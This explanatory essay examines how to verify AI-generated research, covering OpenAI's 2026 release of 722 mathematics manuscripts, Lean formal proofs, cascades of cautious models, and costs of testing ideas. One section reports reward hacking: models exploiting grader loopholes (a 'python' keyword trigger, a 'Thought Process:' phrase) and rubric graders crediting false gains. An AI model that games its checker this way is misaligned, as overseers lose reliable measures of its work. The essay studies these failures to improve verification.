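Mathematics comes close to the ideal because a program can check a complete proof in Lean step by step. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

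That is a success rate of about 9% per problem. If the model had written a faulty proof for each of the other roughly 3,600 problems, a reviewer who missed 5% of faulty proofs would have approved about 180 of them, or about one for every two real results. A reliable proof verifier would keep the real results and discard almost all the faulty proofs.

But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model did write thousands of faulty proofs. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's announcement of the release, doesn't describe what the model did on the problems it didn't solve, and the ten summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI published are all for proofs in the release. On the unsolved problems, the model may have been cautious and admitted that it was stuck, or it may have presented faulty proofs as correct and relied on a filter to reject them. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark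 on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. The number of attempted problems partly answers that complaint, but it doesn't show how many wrong proofs the model produced for each right one.

An August release of ten results had the same gap. The tokens needed to find those solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. The average October result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time, which Leech and colleagues value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each unsolved problem used as much, the cost per result was about eleven times higher. Even the top of that range, about $11,000, is cheap for solving a problem that has been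 open for decades.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. Three withdrawals among the roughly 400 manuscripts without code is a low rate, though Leech and colleagues counted another 14 proofs in the release that had needed repairs.

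An earlier test shows how hard it is to check such work without Lean. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported that OpenAI first counted six solutions as probably right, then dropped one from the count. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the solutions were hard to verify without expert review.

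### What people still have to check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must still check that this statement is the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct and compiles. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero.

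Lean would reject any proof of that false statement. A statement weaker than the intended theorem is harder to catch, because its proof can be valid. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Xena saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail.

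Translation errors cause more trouble when a program also writes the formal statement. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Only 84.5% of the answers it approved were right.

Writing the formal proof itself now takes far less time. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. That proof is 13 million lines long, and Xena describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

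A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. OpenAI's release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Lean code accompanied the proof, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has long worked on the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI's help. The day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Mathematicians who want to build on these results will also have to understand the proofs, which is slower than checking them.

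### Asking the cautious model first

A model's own abstentions can take over part of the checker's job. Mohamadi and colleagues had trained separate models on the island puzzles with different wrong-answer penalties. They then combined them in a cascade:

1. Give the puzzle to the most cautious model, trained with λ at 10.
2. If it answers, accept the answer.
3. If it abstains, pass the puzzle to the λ = 5 model, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0, until one answers.

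The cascade solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries per puzzle, while the λ = 0 model alone solved 84%. On competition mathematics, a cascade reached 90.0% accuracy with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. This was about as accurate as a majority vote among 16 attempts and took far fewer queries.

The boldest model gets only the puzzles that the others declined, so its guesses can't displace their more reliable answers. But it almost never abstains, so nearly all of the 12% of puzzles that the cascade fails to solve must get wrong answers. At a penalty of 1 point per error, the full cascade scores about 0.76 points per puzzle, slightly more than the λ = 1 model's 0.75. At a penalty of 10, it scores about −0.3, while the λ = 1 model scores about 0.5. When the penalty for errors is high, the cascade should stop before it reaches the boldest model and hand the puzzle to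 a person.

Self-cascading uses a single model. When the model abstains, the system asks it the same question again, and it may find an answer because its reasoning varies between attempts. This raised the λ = 1 model's accuracy on the puzzles from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model had declined 19.5% of the puzzles at first, so repeated attempts recovered about three quarters of them. Mohamadi and colleagues report smaller gains on competition mathematics.

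Both methods need a model that abstains for good reasons. A system that instead kept asking for research ideas until a checker approved one would not make the approved idea any more reliable. In the first example, where one idea in a hundred is right, the first idea the checker approved would still have only a 17% chance of being right.

### When a model learns to fool its checker

The calculations so far treat the checker's error rate as fixed, but real checkers make very different kinds of mistakes. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and approved no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and approved 33.6% of wrong ones. If one answer in 100 were right, only about 2.5% of the answers the language model approved would be right. Software tests also let errors through. An audit of SWE-bench Verified searched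 for incorrect repairs that would pass the tests and found them for 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

Such errors are much less damaging in training than in filtering if they happen at random. Gupta and Joshi explain that, with F the share of wrong answers approved and M the share of right ones rejected, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks to

J = 1 − F − M.

With F at 5% and M at 0, J is 0.95, so training keeps 95% of its signal. The checker may therefore still be decent for training, even though it filters long shots poorly. Random false approvals reinforce wrong answers, but they don't consistently reinforce any one kind. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. Other models are less robust, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed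 when rewards were reversed on 30% of the questions.

A checker's errors are far more dangerous when the model can trigger them. In a controlled arithmetic task, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader approved any answer containing the word "python". When a model was trained against a language-model judge that too readily rewarded the openings of arguments, 94% of its outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In the arithmetic task, a trigger that worked only half the time did not come to dominate the model's answers, because it offered too little advantage.

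Bold ideas would make such tricks more attractive because they succeed less often. Suppose the checker is perfect apart from one loophole. A model that solves a task 85% of the time gains little from a trick that works half the time, but a model whose honest ideas succeed 1% of the time gets more reward from any trick that works more than 1% of the time.

A checker that is adequate at first can also become less reliable as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. It also rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest. Used to filter proposals, such a verifier would approve many that were persuasive but wrong and reject about half of the correct ones that mattered most.

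*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tracked this problem during training on medical and scientific questions. The reward came from a grader, a language model that checked each reply against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models from different companies examined the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied. The table shows how often all three rejected the grader's verdict.

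| Subject and grader | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones. A developer who measured its error rate only then would have badly underestimated how many of the later gains were false.

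Even with the stronger grader, judges that used the list preferred the trained model's replies, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained replies covered more of the listed points but were less accurate and less concise. A grader using a list of criteria for research ideas could similarly reward a proposal for mentioning a control group or a novel mechanism, even if the experiment didn't make sense.

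### When trying an idea is slow or dangerous

Si and colleagues' evolutionary search could test bold research ideas because a computer ran each experiment. Their training run on the post-training task went through 10,240 ideas. If each idea had taken one laboratory a week to test, the run would have needed almost 200 laboratory-years. Most biologists or materials scientists could test only a small fraction of that number, so their models would have to propose ideas that are more likely to work, or the ideas would have to pass a quick screening first. That screening would have to rely on predictions, which brings back the problem of false approvals.

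In some fields, trying an idea can itself do harm. A trial can show that a treatment injures patients, but only after it has injured some of them. Even if the trial is free and always accurate, the idea is worth trying only if its chance of success meets the ordinary answer threshold, with the harm of a failed trial as the penalty. If a failed trial does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the idea needs a 91% chance of working. A safer test, such as a simulation or an experiment on cells, can reduce that harm, and a rule that penalises specific dangerous actions can block some trials before they start. A model could still propose such ideas freely, provided that nobody carried them out until safer tests had raised the chance of success above the threshold.
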